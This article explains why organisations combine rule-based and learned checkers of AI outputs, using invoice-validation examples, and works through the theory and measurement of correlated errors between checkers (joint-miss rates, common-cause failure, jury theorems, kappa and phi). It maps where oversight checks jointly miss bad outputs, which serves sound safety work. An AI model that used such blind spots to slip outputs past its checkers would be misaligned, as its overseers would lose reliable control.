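# Combining rule-based and learned checkers of AI outputs: the case for mixing them and the evidence on correlated errors

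## What a mixed ensemble of checkers is and why it is proposed

An automatic checker is a program or model that accepts or rejects the output of another AI model, usually before anyone acts on it. Some checkers apply rules that a programmer wrote, and others are models trained on data. Organisations that run language models often use several checkers at once. An ensemble is a group of checkers whose verdicts feed into one decision, and a mixed ensemble contains both kinds. The usual argument for mixing is that the two kinds make different mistakes, so fewer bad outputs should get past every checker, though how far this is true has to be measured.

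### One output and four checkers

Suppose a language model reads a scanned invoice for ten office chairs at €90 each, plus €100 for delivery. With 20% value-added tax (VAT), the total is €1,200, payable within 60 days. The model fills in a record (invoice number, date, currency, line amounts, tax, total) and adds a sentence about the payment terms.

A schema test checks that the required fields exist and hold the right type of value. Peppol's *CEN EN16931 UBL*, a rule list from a network for exchanging electronic invoices, requires an invoice number, an issue date and a currency code, among other things. The test rejects a record with no currency, but it passes one with a total of €1,020 whether or not that total is correct, because 1,020 is a valid number. In an example from *validation pipeline*, an explainer on European invoice rules, an invoice with a line of €10.90 and a stated sum of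 lines of €999.00 passes the schema test.

An arithmetic check recomputes the sums. Peppol's rule *BR-CO-15*, for example, requires the total with VAT to equal the total without VAT plus the VAT. This check rejects the €1,020. But if the model misreads the delivery charge as €200 and adjusts the tax and total to match, every sum agrees and the record passes. The check also doesn't cover the sentence about payment terms.

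A trained classifier could be a small model fitted to past records that staff marked good or bad. It might flag the €200 because this supplier's delivery charges have always been lower, even though nobody wrote a rule about that. It will tend to miss kinds of error absent from its training examples, and a single wrong digit may barely change its score.

A language-model judge receives the invoice text, the record and grading instructions. It is the only one of the four with a good chance of noticing that the summary says "due on delivery" where the invoice allows 60 days. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared judges' wrong verdicts with human reasoning and found that judges erred mainly by treating a requirement as fully met on partial evidence or by imposing requirements that the grading instructions did not contain.

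If the text-recognition software first misreads "60 days" as "80 days", all four checkers will probably pass the record, because they all work from the same misread text.

*Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule-based half of this arrangement on real receipts. It applied a schema test, then a test that each extracted value appears verbatim in the recognised text, then an arithmetic test. In one run, with an 8-billion-parameter model trained for the task, 74 of every 100 records were right in every field before the tests. The first two tests removed nothing. The arithmetic test removed 15 records, and 83.5% of the remaining 85 were fully right. These figures imply that it removed 12 of the 26 faulty records and 3 of the 74 good ones.

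The models date from 2024 and newer ones would make fewer errors, but the way errors got past the rules does not depend on the model's age. The software skips any equation with a missing field, so a record with few fields faces few checks. The rules also raised false alarms, rejecting 3.5% of the hand-corrected reference records in one dataset and 4.5% in another because they broke the arithmetic. The most common reason was confusion between commas and full stops in numbers. Other reasons were discounts printed only as a rate, faded or cropped receipts, and shops' own addition errors.

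### Terms

A rule-based checker, such as the schema test or the arithmetic check, makes decisions using explicit code, while a learned checker, such as the classifier or the judge, uses trained parameters. The literature also calls checkers validators, verifiers, monitors or guardrails. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes the usual trade-off: model-based checkers can test for more but make more errors and are harder to control, while coded ones are reliable and readable but limited in what they can test.

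A false accept is a bad output that a checker passes, like the 14 faulty receipts. A false reject is a good output that it blocks, like the 3 good receipts. A joint miss is a bad output that two checkers both pass. Mixed ensembles are proposed as a way to reduce joint misses.

Language models now write many of the rules, which blurs the line between rule-based and learned checkers. A checker that a model wrote as code still counts as rule-based because the code makes the decision, but its mistakes may come from the model.

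### Ways to combine verdicts

The same checkers make a strict or a lenient ensemble depending on how their verdicts combine.

| Combination rule | The ensemble passes a bad output when | The ensemble blocks a good output when |
|---|---|---|
| Every checker must accept | every checker misses the fault | any one checker wrongly rejects |
| One acceptance suffices | any one checker misses the fault | every checker wrongly rejects |
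| Majority vote | more than half miss the fault | more than half wrongly reject |
| Weighted score | the combined score clears the threshold anyway | the combined score falls short |
| Cascade | the cheap checker clears it, or refers it and the costly one misses the fault | whichever checker decides wrongly rejects |

In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) catalogue thirteen ways to couple language models with rules, several of which are combination rules in this sense. Their Fail-Safe Union applies the rule in the first row of the table to an ordered scale of outcomes, and the strictest verdict from any source wins. For a payment, the outcomes might be release, hold and block. If a model fails to answer, that counts as a hold, so an outage cannot release money. They recommend the pattern only where wrongly holding something does much less harm than wrongly releasing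 it, and where a person can handle what the system holds.

Accepting an output if any checker accepts it makes sense when the checkers are too strict rather than too lax. For example, an exact text comparison rejects 03.11.2024 when the reference is 2024-11-03, but a second checker that parses date formats can accept it.

Handschuh and colleagues describe a voting setup in which several models answer the same question and a rule counts the answers. The rule can record the size of the majority, or mark a disagreement as unclear and escalate it.

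*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the software company FlowX.AI that uses weighted scores. An extracted amount scores higher if it matches the source text, is near a label such as "Total:", has a valid format and falls in a plausible range. Records with low scores go to a person.

In a cascade, the first checker processes every item and passes only some to a second that takes more resources to run. The catalogue's version, Division by Competence, applies rules first and sends the cases they cannot decide to a model for assessment. A person then decides those cases, with the model's assessment attached as a note. The model's stated confidence does not determine which cases are handed over, because Handschuh and colleagues do not trust it for that purpose.

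Most of the other patterns concern control rather than voting. In Model as Sensor, for instance, a language model reads a document and proposes facts, each with a quotation, and a rule accepts a fact only if its quotation appears in the document.

### The argument for mixing

Advocates rarely write the argument out in full. It needs something like these premises:

1. Checkers of the same sort have a lot in common: training data, methods and inputs.
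2. What they have in common makes them miss the same bad outputs.
3. Rule-based checkers miss bad outputs for other reasons: nobody wrote a rule for the case, the rule expects a particular format, or the code has a bug.
4. Those reasons affect different outputs from the ones that learned checkers miss.

If all four hold, the checkers in a mixed ensemble should miss the same errors less often than those in an equally large ensemble of one type with similar individual error rates.

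The first premise is partly true by construction, since two judges given the same prompt and document share their inputs. Shared training data is plausible but hard to confirm from outside. The other three premises are empirical and easy to accept too quickly.

For the second, Răduță and colleagues argue that a judge can share the bias towards plausible text that produced the error. Handschuh and colleagues list Self-Judge among their failure patterns, in which a model grades its own answer, or that of a close relative, and both the answer and the grade are wrong. *Pramana* (2026), a critique of ensembles of model reviewers, cites work in which judges favoured the outputs of models that shared their lineage. These findings concern a judge and the model it grades, so applying them to joint misses by two judges requires a further inference. In contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics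 in Agentic Scenarios?* found that leading judges from three vendors shared only 16% to 21% of their errors on average.

The third premise is well documented. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write coded checkers for 222 tasks, then ran the checkers on hidden good and bad solutions. One checker's list of permitted tools omitted a harmless read-only query, so the checker rejected all nine valid solutions to a banking task. Another counted office items with a keyword list that lacked "Headphones". Others accepted only one way of writing a currency or a device number. The benchmarks that supplied the tasks also had bugs. In 35 tasks, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

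Most of these failures are false rejects, which cannot produce a joint miss. The best model's checkers rejected 94.6% of bad solutions but accepted only 67.4% of good ones. The failures that matter for premise 3 are missing coverage and the skipped-test bug, because they let bad outputs through. The study also gives a reason to doubt that model-written rules are a separate source of judgement. The models tested their own checkers before submitting them, and in the cases Yin and colleagues examined, the tests often contained the same mistaken assumptions as the code.

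The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A rule and a judge can fail for unrelated reasons and still fail on the same outputs, if some outputs are hard to check. Răduță and colleagues state that the share of errors escaping their system is the product of its layers' miss rates. This holds only if the layers miss errors independently, which the paper assumes, and the figures in its example are illustrative.

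Some direct evidence supports premise 4. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) ran several detectors on the same chemical claims, including a coded checker and a method that sampled a model eight times and flagged claims on which the samples disagreed. On formation energies, the sampling method caught 67% of the errors and the coded checker caught 31%, but the coded checker did best where it could reliably extract the claim.

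Handschuh and colleagues report a more striking case, an invoice-payment agent from a hackathon. Of 300 synthetic invoices that should not have been paid, an 8-billion-parameter model alone let through 178, coded checks alone let through 89, and the Fail-Safe Union of the two let through none. A blind run, done before the team added further checks, is a better guide. Of 600 invoices, the model let through 337, the checks 174 and the union 29. If the model and the checks had missed invoices independently, the union would have let through about 98. Their misses therefore overlapped less here than expected by chance, as premise 4 requires.

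### Second opinions and division of labour

Many mixed systems give different kinds of error to different checkers, so they do not provide two opinions on the same error. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that checks damage reports on medical devices. Code compares dates and identifiers with the source, because these either match or do not. A learned measure of similarity handles free text, where exact comparison is useless. The code therefore does most of the checking for wrong serial numbers, and the similarity measure does most of it for invented sentences. The system detected over 83% of invented structured details and 72% of invented free-text content.

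*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this division of labour to practitioners, with deterministic checks wherever they exist and model judges for what code cannot test. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for the same division in robotics. A filter on physical motion cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous in context, and a model that reasons about context is too slow to prevent a collision.

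The case for dividing the work among checkers is strong even if their errors are correlated, because it requires only that each checker covers something the others do not. Correlation matters when two checkers examine the same property and someone relies on the second to catch the first one's errors.

### Five meanings of "diverse"

Claims about diverse checkers often leave open what differs. There are at least five possibilities:

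- Architecture, meaning how the checker computes. Two neural networks can have different designs and the same training data.
- Vendor, meaning who built it. Two companies may train similar designs on overlapping text from the web, so a different vendor is at best an indirect sign of some other difference.
- Training data. One classifier might learn from an insurer's records and another from a retailer's.
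- Evidence, meaning what the checker reads. A judge that sees only the record cannot tell that an amount is missing from the invoice; a judge with the invoice can.
- Method of checking. Recomputing a sum, measuring disagreement among samples and asking a judge are different routes to a verdict.

Two checkers can use different methods and still rely on the same evidence. The verbatim test on receipts, for example, uses a completely different method from a judge that reads the same recognised text, but a text-recognition error can make both fail. A schema test and a judge differ in several ways at once, so if such a pair does well, the result alone is not enough to tell which difference was responsible.

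Nuclear engineers have long faced this problem, which they call common-cause failure, in which several safety systems fail together because of something they share. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) distinguishes between using different technologies (analogue and digital), different approaches within a technology (microprocessors and programmable logic chips) and different architectures within a technology (two makes of microprocessor). By analogy, pairing a rule-based checker with a learned judge is close to the first kind of diversity, and pairing two learned judges from different vendors is close to the last.

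The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) adds identical requirements, a shared cause that the five meanings leave out. If a company's payment policy never mentions duplicate invoices, neither the programmer nor the author of the judge's instructions is likely to include a check for them, and the ensemble may let the same bill be paid twice however varied its members are. The same guidance warns that the 2010 report's method for scoring diversity has not been benchmarked and should not be the only basis for claiming that a system is diverse enough.

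### The case against adding checkers

Rules cover only the failures that their writers foresaw, a limit that Handschuh and colleagues concede for their own patterns. Another rule therefore does little for someone who worries mainly about novel errors. A new rule also removes no joint misses if the judge already catches everything the rule catches.

New checkers also add errors. When every checker must accept an output, false rejects accumulate. In the hackathon, the union of checkers held 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held 2. A rule can also be a poor fit for the model. When Handschuh and colleagues required a small open model to support each extracted value with an exact quotation, accuracy fell from 60% to 45% because the rule threw out correct values that the model had quoted badly. On an easy review of five documents, a stronger model alone was right in all 12 runs.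 It cost 0.28 cents, compared with 0.72 for the hybrid, and took a third of the time.

Rules usually take little compute to run. Shrivastava (2026), in *COVE*, measured 0.26 milliseconds per output for a set of coded checks at the software company Infosys, with no extra model calls, whereas a judge needs at least one call for every output it grades. Writing and maintaining the rules takes more effort. The receipt schema of Hemmer and colleagues has 53 fields but allows only one tax rate per document besides untaxed amounts, so the arithmetic check can't handle an invoice with two rates without more programming.

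## Theory: what shared errors do to a group of checkers

How much a second checker helps depends on how often it misses the same bad outputs as the first. Probability theory shows how this shared miss rate depends on each checker's own miss rate and on the correlation between their errors, though theory alone can't give the shared rate for a real pair. It also gives a reason to expect some correlation even between checkers built separately.

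### The joint-miss rate of two checkers

Consider only the bad outputs, and suppose that a judge misses a share p₁ of them and a classifier misses a share p₂. Let E₁ be 1 for an output that the judge misses and 0 for one that it catches, and let E₂ do the same for the classifier. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only on a joint miss, so the joint-miss rate is the average of that product. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is, by definition, this average minus p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives

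joint-miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this identity to pairs of language models that judge the same true-or-false claims. The term p₁p₂ is the rate at which both models would err if their errors were independent, and the rest is what correlation adds or subtracts.

The miss rates of two checkers, p₁ and p₂, are enough to set upper and lower limits on how often both miss the same error. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because every joint miss is a miss by each checker. If p₁ and p₂ add up to more than 1, the joint miss rate must be at least p₁ + p₂ − 1.

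Suppose the judge misses 10% of bad outputs and the classifier misses 5%. If their errors are independent, they both miss the same 0.5% of bad outputs. A correlation of ρ = 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.30 × 0.218, or about 2 percentage points, which raises the joint-miss rate to about 2.5%. The rate peaks at 5%, when the judge misses everything the classifier misses. Even then the correlation is only about 0.69, because two checkers with different miss rates cannot miss exactly the same outputs.

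If we replace the classifier with a set of rules that misses 20% of bad outputs but has a correlation of only 0.1 with the judge, the joint-miss rate is 2% + 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.40, or 3.2%. This more diverse pair lets more bad outputs through than the judge and classifier do. To match the classifier, the rules would need a correlation with the judge of about 0.04 or less. Gorbett and colleagues make the general point that a more diverse second model may be less correlated with the first but have a higher error rate.

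They add that the correlation term is often small next to the independent one. This is true of checkers that err a lot. Two that each miss 40%, with correlation ρ = 0.2, jointly miss 20.8%, of which independence accounts for 16 points. For accurate checkers, the correlation term can be much the larger. Two that each miss 1%, with ρ = 0.3, jointly miss about 0.31%, roughly thirty times the 0.01% that independence would give. When the two miss rates are equal and small, ρ is approximately the share of one checker's misses that the other also misses. Correlation therefore matters most when someone has already made each checker accurate and hopes that a second one will multiply the protection.

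### Why separately built checkers miss the same outputs

In the 1980s, engineers hoped that programs written by teams working separately would fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gave a reason why they would not. Its model also applies to checkers if we replace programs with checkers and inputs with bad outputs.

Imagine all the checkers that a given method of development might produce. For a bad output x, let θ(x) be the share of those checkers that miss it. This is the output's difficulty. If two teams work separately, then for that particular output the chance that both of their checkers miss it is θ(x)². Over all bad outputs, the joint-miss rate is the average of θ², and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

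joint-miss rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every bad output is equally hard. Otherwise, the checkers miss the same outputs more often than they would if their errors were independent, even though neither team influenced the other. When one checker misses an output, that output is more likely to be a hard one, so the other checker is more likely to have missed it too.

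*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) works through an invented example with five inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, so if two programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003%. In the example, both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times that rate, because the failures are concentrated in a small share of inputs and every program handles the rest.

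Inputs can vary in difficulty for reasons unrelated to how well anyone understands the problem. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes programs for a nuclear reactor protection system that failed on the same inputs although their underlying faults had little or nothing in common. The output was 1 if any of several conditions held, so a wrongly computed condition affected the output only when all the others were false. On those inputs, the faults in both programs showed at once.

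Many checkers have this structure, since they reject an output if any of several tests fails. A bug in one test lets a bad output through only when no other test rejects it, so every such checker is more likely to miss outputs with a single fault. If a tenth of bad outputs have just one fault, and the other tests reliably catch the rest, two checkers with unrelated bugs will both miss the same bad output ten times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

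### Different methods, different difficulties

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. Methods A and B have their own difficulty functions, θ_A and θ_B. The joint-miss rate is the average of θ_A·θ_B, which equals the product of the two average miss rates plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B. Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative. If the outputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the pair jointly misses fewer outputs than it would if the two methods' errors were independent.

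Suppose that half of the bad outputs contain a wrong amount and the other half contain an unsupported sentence. A checker that specializes in amounts misses 1% of the wrong amounts and 30% of the unsupported sentences. A checker that specializes in wording misses 30% of the wrong amounts and 1% of the unsupported sentences. An arithmetic rule misses 1% of the wrong amounts and all of the unsupported sentences, because it checks only amounts. Assume that the checkers' misses are independent within each class.

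| Pair | Joint misses among wrong amounts | Joint misses among unsupported sentences | Joint misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two amounts specialists | 0.01% | 9% | 4.5% |
| Amounts specialist and wording specialist | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Arithmetic rule and wording specialist | 0.3% | 1% | 0.65% |
| Arithmetic rule and amounts specialist | 0.01% | 30% | 15.0% |

Each specialist misses 15.5% overall, so if their misses were independent, any two would have a joint-miss rate of 2.4%. The actual rate is almost twice that for two specialists of the same kind and about an eighth of it for the mirror-image pair. Correlations of only about +0.16 and −0.16, which look negligible, produce this fifteenfold difference.

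The arithmetic rule misses just over half of all bad outputs, yet adding it to the wording specialist works much better than adding a second wording specialist. The first pair jointly misses 0.65%, compared with 4.5% for the second. The rule adds almost nothing to the amounts specialist, which misses 15.5% on its own. Where a rule has no coverage, the ensemble is only as good as its other members. This is why it helps to divide the work among checkers, and why a low overall error rate is a poor guide to which checker to add.

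In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues thought negative covariance might prove to be a mathematical curiosity and saw no way to justify assuming it for a real system. It did occur in Handschuh and colleagues' blind run of the invoice-payment agent, where the model's misses and those of the coded checks had a correlation of about −0.5. One test on invoices doesn't justify assuming the same elsewhere, but a language model and a set of coded checks differ far more than two teams of programmers do.

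Whatever the covariance, a mixed pair never has more joint misses than the average of the two unmixed pairs. This is because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, so the average of θ_A·θ_B is at most halfway between the averages of θ_A² and θ_B². If the unmixed pairs are equally good, mixing can't increase joint misses. If they aren't, the mixed pair may still have more joint misses than the better unmixed pair, just as the arithmetic rule and the amounts specialist have more than two amounts specialists.

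*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied both models to methods of finding faults in a single program, which is close to checking outputs. The data came from an experiment with two simulated railway-signalling programs, each seeded with eight faults. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 others ran tests. Littlewood and colleagues used the share of students who missed each fault to calculate what pairs of students would miss, assuming that students miss any given fault independently.

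On one program, a code reader missed 44.0% of the faults on average and a tester missed 49.3%. Two readers would both miss 25.3% of the faults, and two testers 32.9%. A reader and a tester would both miss 17.9%, less than the 21.7% expected if their errors were independent. On the other program, the covariance was slightly positive, but a reader and a tester would still miss fewer faults (19.9%) than two readers (23.5%) or two testers (28.2%). Mixing methods can therefore help even when their errors are positively correlated.

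The advantage of a mixed pair depends on the mix of faults. Littlewood and colleagues sorted the sixteen faults into two classes and considered a new program in which both classes were equally common. Two testers then did slightly better than a mixed pair, at 19.2% against 19.4% (lower is better). But that calculation treats all faults within a class as equally hard, which makes pairs that use the same method look better than they are, as Littlewood and colleagues had pointed out for the original data. Reweighting the individual faults instead gives 23.4% for two testers and 19.5% for the mixed pair, so the mixed pair is better again. Estimating the overlap between checkers from broad categories of error risks the same bias.

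### Which overlap matters depends on the combination rule

The joint-miss identity applies to good outputs too, with false-reject rates in place of miss rates, and the correlation may be quite different.

When every checker must accept an output, correlated misses let more bad outputs through, but correlated false rejects help somewhat, because two checkers that reject the same good outputs block fewer of them in total. If one acceptance is enough, both effects reverse.

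Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are bad. The judge misses 10% of the bad outputs and the classifier misses 5%, with ρ = 0.3 as before. They wrongly reject 4% and 2% of good outputs, independently. The judge alone passes 5 bad outputs and blocks 38 good ones. When both must accept, about 1.2 bad outputs pass and 56 good ones are blocked. When either acceptance suffices, 6.3 bad outputs pass and fewer than one good output is blocked. Compared with using the judge alone, requiring both to accept prevents about four false accepts but adds 18 false rejects. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which diversity measures don't capture.

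Bishop compares majority voting among three programs with a pair that fails safe whenever its two programs disagree. If each program is sound with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the pair is safe with probability 0.99 and the majority is right with probability 0.97. For checkers, 1% of bad outputs would pass a pair that blocks whenever its members disagree, and 2.8% would pass a majority of three. But the pair also blocks more good outputs. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of them, the pair blocks 19% and the majority blocks 2.8%.

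Under majority voting, diversity can even do harm. Littlewood and colleagues note that a varied trio of programs can do worse than three that use one method, with no difference in individual reliability. A simple case has three rare classes of error, each making up 10% of bad outputs, and three checkers that catch everything else. Suppose each checker is blind to two of the three classes:

- If all three are blind to the same two classes, the majority misses 20% of bad outputs, exactly as each checker does alone.
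- If each is blind to a different two, every rare class gets past exactly two checkers, and the majority misses 30%.

Had the rule been that every checker must accept, the varied trio would have missed nothing.

In a cascade, the second checker never sees the bad outputs that the first one clears. Suppose the first checker rejects 76% of bad outputs, clears 4% and refers 20%. Even a perfect second checker leaves 4% undetected. If the second checker misses 5% of the bad outputs it receives, the total undetected is 5%. But the first checker refers the outputs it finds doubtful, and these may be hard for the second checker as well. If it misses 15% of them, the total rises to 7%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) makes a similar point about cascades of models that answer questions, which is that a good signal for when to refer is not enough if the stronger model does badly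 on the questions it receives.

### Condorcet's theorem and larger panels

The best-known argument for adding voters comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. His theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that each voter decides between two options, that all voters have the same probability of being right, which exceeds one half, and that they are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. It approaches 1 because of the law of large numbers. In a big enough panel, the share of correct votes settles near each voter's own probability of being right, which is more than half.

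Keeping voters apart doesn't make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that can mislead several voters at once, including shared evidence, concepts and working conditions. For checkers, these might be a misread document, shared training text or the same grading instructions.

A later version of the theorem requires votes to be independent only once their common causes are known, but it also requires every voter to be right more than half the time under every possible set of those causes. The second requirement is hard to meet because some circumstances mislead nearly everyone. Conditioning on more of the common causes makes the first requirement more plausible but the second less so.

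The table below describes a panel that decides by majority, in which each checker misses 20% of bad outputs. The middle column assumes that all misses are independent. The last column assumes that 80% of the bad outputs are easy to catch and 20% are hard. Each checker misses 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, and the misses are independent only within each group.

| Checkers on the panel | Bad outputs missed, all independent | Bad outputs missed, with a hard fifth |
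|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 14.3% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| 101 | almost none | 19.6% |

Up to five checkers, enlarging the panel helps more on easy outputs than it hurts on hard ones. Beyond that, additional votes mostly make the majority more likely to be wrong on hard outputs, and the panel's miss rate climbs back towards 20%. A larger panel of similar checkers can therefore be worse than a small one, even though each checker is right 80% of the time.

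### The all-wrong rate and what pairs cannot show

Instead of taking a majority vote, a rule for combining verdicts might learn which checker to trust on which output, but its performance would still have a ceiling. Chen proves this for any rule that always returns the answer of one of its members, including majority votes, cascades and routers (programs that pick a model for each query).

Let β be the all-wrong rate, the share of items on which every member is wrong. A selection rule always returns some member's answer, so it is wrong on all of those items and its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. An ideal selector that found a correct member whenever there was one would reach that limit. The largest possible improvement over the best single member is therefore that member's error rate minus β. If the best checker errs on 10% of outputs and all the checkers err together on 4%, no selection rule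 can gain more than 6 percentage points.

The ceiling may be far above the achievable accuracy. A checker that accepts everything and one that rejects everything are never both wrong, so their ceiling is 100%, but their verdicts carry no information about the output. The proof also doesn't cover rules that combine scores. Three checkers might each pass an output with a slightly raised suspicion score, while a rule that adds the scores rejects it.

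With two checkers, the miss rates and the correlation determine the joint-miss rate exactly. With three or more, correlations between pairs no longer determine the all-wrong rate. The smallest demonstration uses three checkers that each err half the time. In one case their errors are independent. The other two cases use the exclusive-or operation, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

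- In the even case, the third checker errs when exactly one of the other two errs, so the number of errors is always zero or two.
- In the odd case, it errs when both of the others err or neither does, so the number of errors is always one or three.

| | Independent | Even | Odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker errs | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Exactly one errs | 3/8 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Exactly two err | 3/8 | 3/4 | 0 |
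| All three err | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Correlation of every pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority is wrong | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

In each case, any two checkers err together a quarter of the time, which is exactly 1/2 × 1/2, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the all-wrong rate is 1/8, 0 or 1/4, depending on the case. Chen uses the even and odd cases to prove that no statistic calculated from pairs can determine the all-wrong rate. A low all-wrong rate isn't always desirable either, as the last row shows: the even trio is never unanimously wrong, but its majority vote is wrong three times in four.

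The problem also arises at more realistic error rates than one half. Suppose the three checkers always catch the same 80% of bad outputs and behave like one of these trios on the other 20%. Each then misses 10% overall, and every pair has a correlation of about 0.44. All three miss 2.5% of bad outputs in the independent case, none in the even case and 5% in the odd case. Someone who knew only the miss rates and pairwise correlations could not tell whether a strict ensemble, which rejects an output if any checker flags it, lets through no bad outputs or 5% of them.

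The odd and even patterns are contrived. Shared errors more plausibly come from an occasional event that makes every checker fail at once, such as the misread "80 days" in the invoice example. Chen models this as a common shock. With probability π all the checkers err together, and otherwise each errs independently with probability α. The probability that all m checkers err is then π + (1 − π)αᵐ. If π is 2% and α is 8%, one checker misses 9.8% of bad outputs, two jointly miss 2.6% and three miss 2.05%. Adding more checkers brings the rate closer to 2% but never below it.

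The single-factor Gaussian copula, a common way to extrapolate from pairs to a larger group, treats each member's errors as the result of one shared, normally distributed influence plus some noise of its own. It can match the common-shock model's error rates and pairwise correlation exactly. As the group grows, however, the copula's predicted all-wrong rate falls to zero while the true rate stays above π, and Chen proves that the ratio between them grows without limit. In the invoice example, a tenth checker that read the same recognised text would leave the 2% unchanged, but one that read the original scan might reduce it.

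## How shared errors are measured

Measuring how far two checkers' errors overlap requires running both on the same outputs and knowing which outputs are bad. There are several ways to summarise the results, and they can give quite different impressions of the same pair.

### One table, five numbers

Suppose checkers A and B examine the same 1,000 bad outputs:

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
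| A misses | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| A catches | 25 | 875 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A misses 10% and B misses 5%, like the judge and the classifier in the earlier example. At least five measures of overlap follow from these counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-miss rate | 25 / 1,000 | 2.5% | how many bad outputs get past both |
| Phi (φ) | (25 × 875 − 75 × 25) / √(100 × 900 × 50 × 950) | 0.31 | how strongly a miss by one goes with a miss by the other |
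| Share of phi's attainable maximum | 0.31 / 0.69 | 44% | how close the overlap is to the most these miss rates allow |
| Error consistency (κ) | (0.90 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) | 0.29 | how much more often both succeed or both fail than chance would produce |
| Share of B's misses that A catches | 25 / 50 | 50% | what A adds for someone who already uses B |

The joint-miss rate matters most to anyone who requires both checkers to accept. Here it is five times what independence would predict.

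For yes/no data, the correlation ρ used earlier is called phi. Gorbett and colleagues also report phi as a share of its maximum possible value, because it can't reach 1 when two checkers have different miss rates. This adjustment matters a lot when a narrow rule is paired with an accurate judge. If the rule misses 40% of bad outputs and the judge misses 1%, phi can't exceed 0.12. A phi of 0.12 would then mean that the rule misses every bad output the judge misses and so adds nothing to the judge, even though the value looks negligible.

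Error consistency comes from research on vision. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) examined whether people and image classifiers get the same pictures wrong. It applied Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between raters, to records of which pictures each one got right. In the table, A and B both succeed or both fail on 90% of outputs, while independent checkers with the same miss rates would do so on 86%. The excess is 4 points out of a possible 14, which gives an error consistency of 0.29.

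Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa for two classifiers with the same accuracy as the probability that one copies the other's result rather than answering independently. They also warn that kappa can't be high when the accuracies differ a lot, is zero whenever exactly one classifier is perfect, and is undefined when both are.

Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa or phi. Phi is a correlation coefficient, and Geirhos and colleagues rejected correlation as a measure of agreement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, prefers phi, arguing that kappa mixes up how common errors are with how strongly they depend on each other. The choice matters little if a study also reports both checkers' miss rates, because readers can then use either measure to calculate how often both checkers, only one, or neither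 missed an error.

The last measure depends on which checker's misses are counted. A catches half of B's misses, and B catches three quarters of A's. If their errors were independent, A would catch 90% of B's misses. For someone who already runs B and is deciding whether to add A, the share of B's misses that A catches is more useful than any correlation.

### When there are several wrong answers

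A checker that accepts or rejects outputs can be wrong about a bad one only by accepting it, so two checkers that are both wrong about it must agree. Much of the evidence on shared errors, however, comes from models that answer multiple-choice questions, where two models can both be wrong but choose different answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. They leave out other questions because accurate models agree on most of them simply by being right. The baseline is how often models would agree if they chose among the wrong options at random. This is a third of the time with three wrong options per question, and it was 12.7% on a second set of questions, most of which had ten options. For ratings on a scale, Kim and colleagues correlate the models' residuals,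 meaning each model's rating minus a person's rating of the same item.

How often two models agree when both are wrong doesn't show how often both are wrong. Two models might nearly always choose the same wrong answer when both err, but err together on only 1% of questions. For yes/no checkers, this agreement rate is always 100% because each question has only one wrong answer, so the measure is useless for them.

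Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which repairs three defects of other measures:

- Plain agreement rises with accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions.
- Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement.
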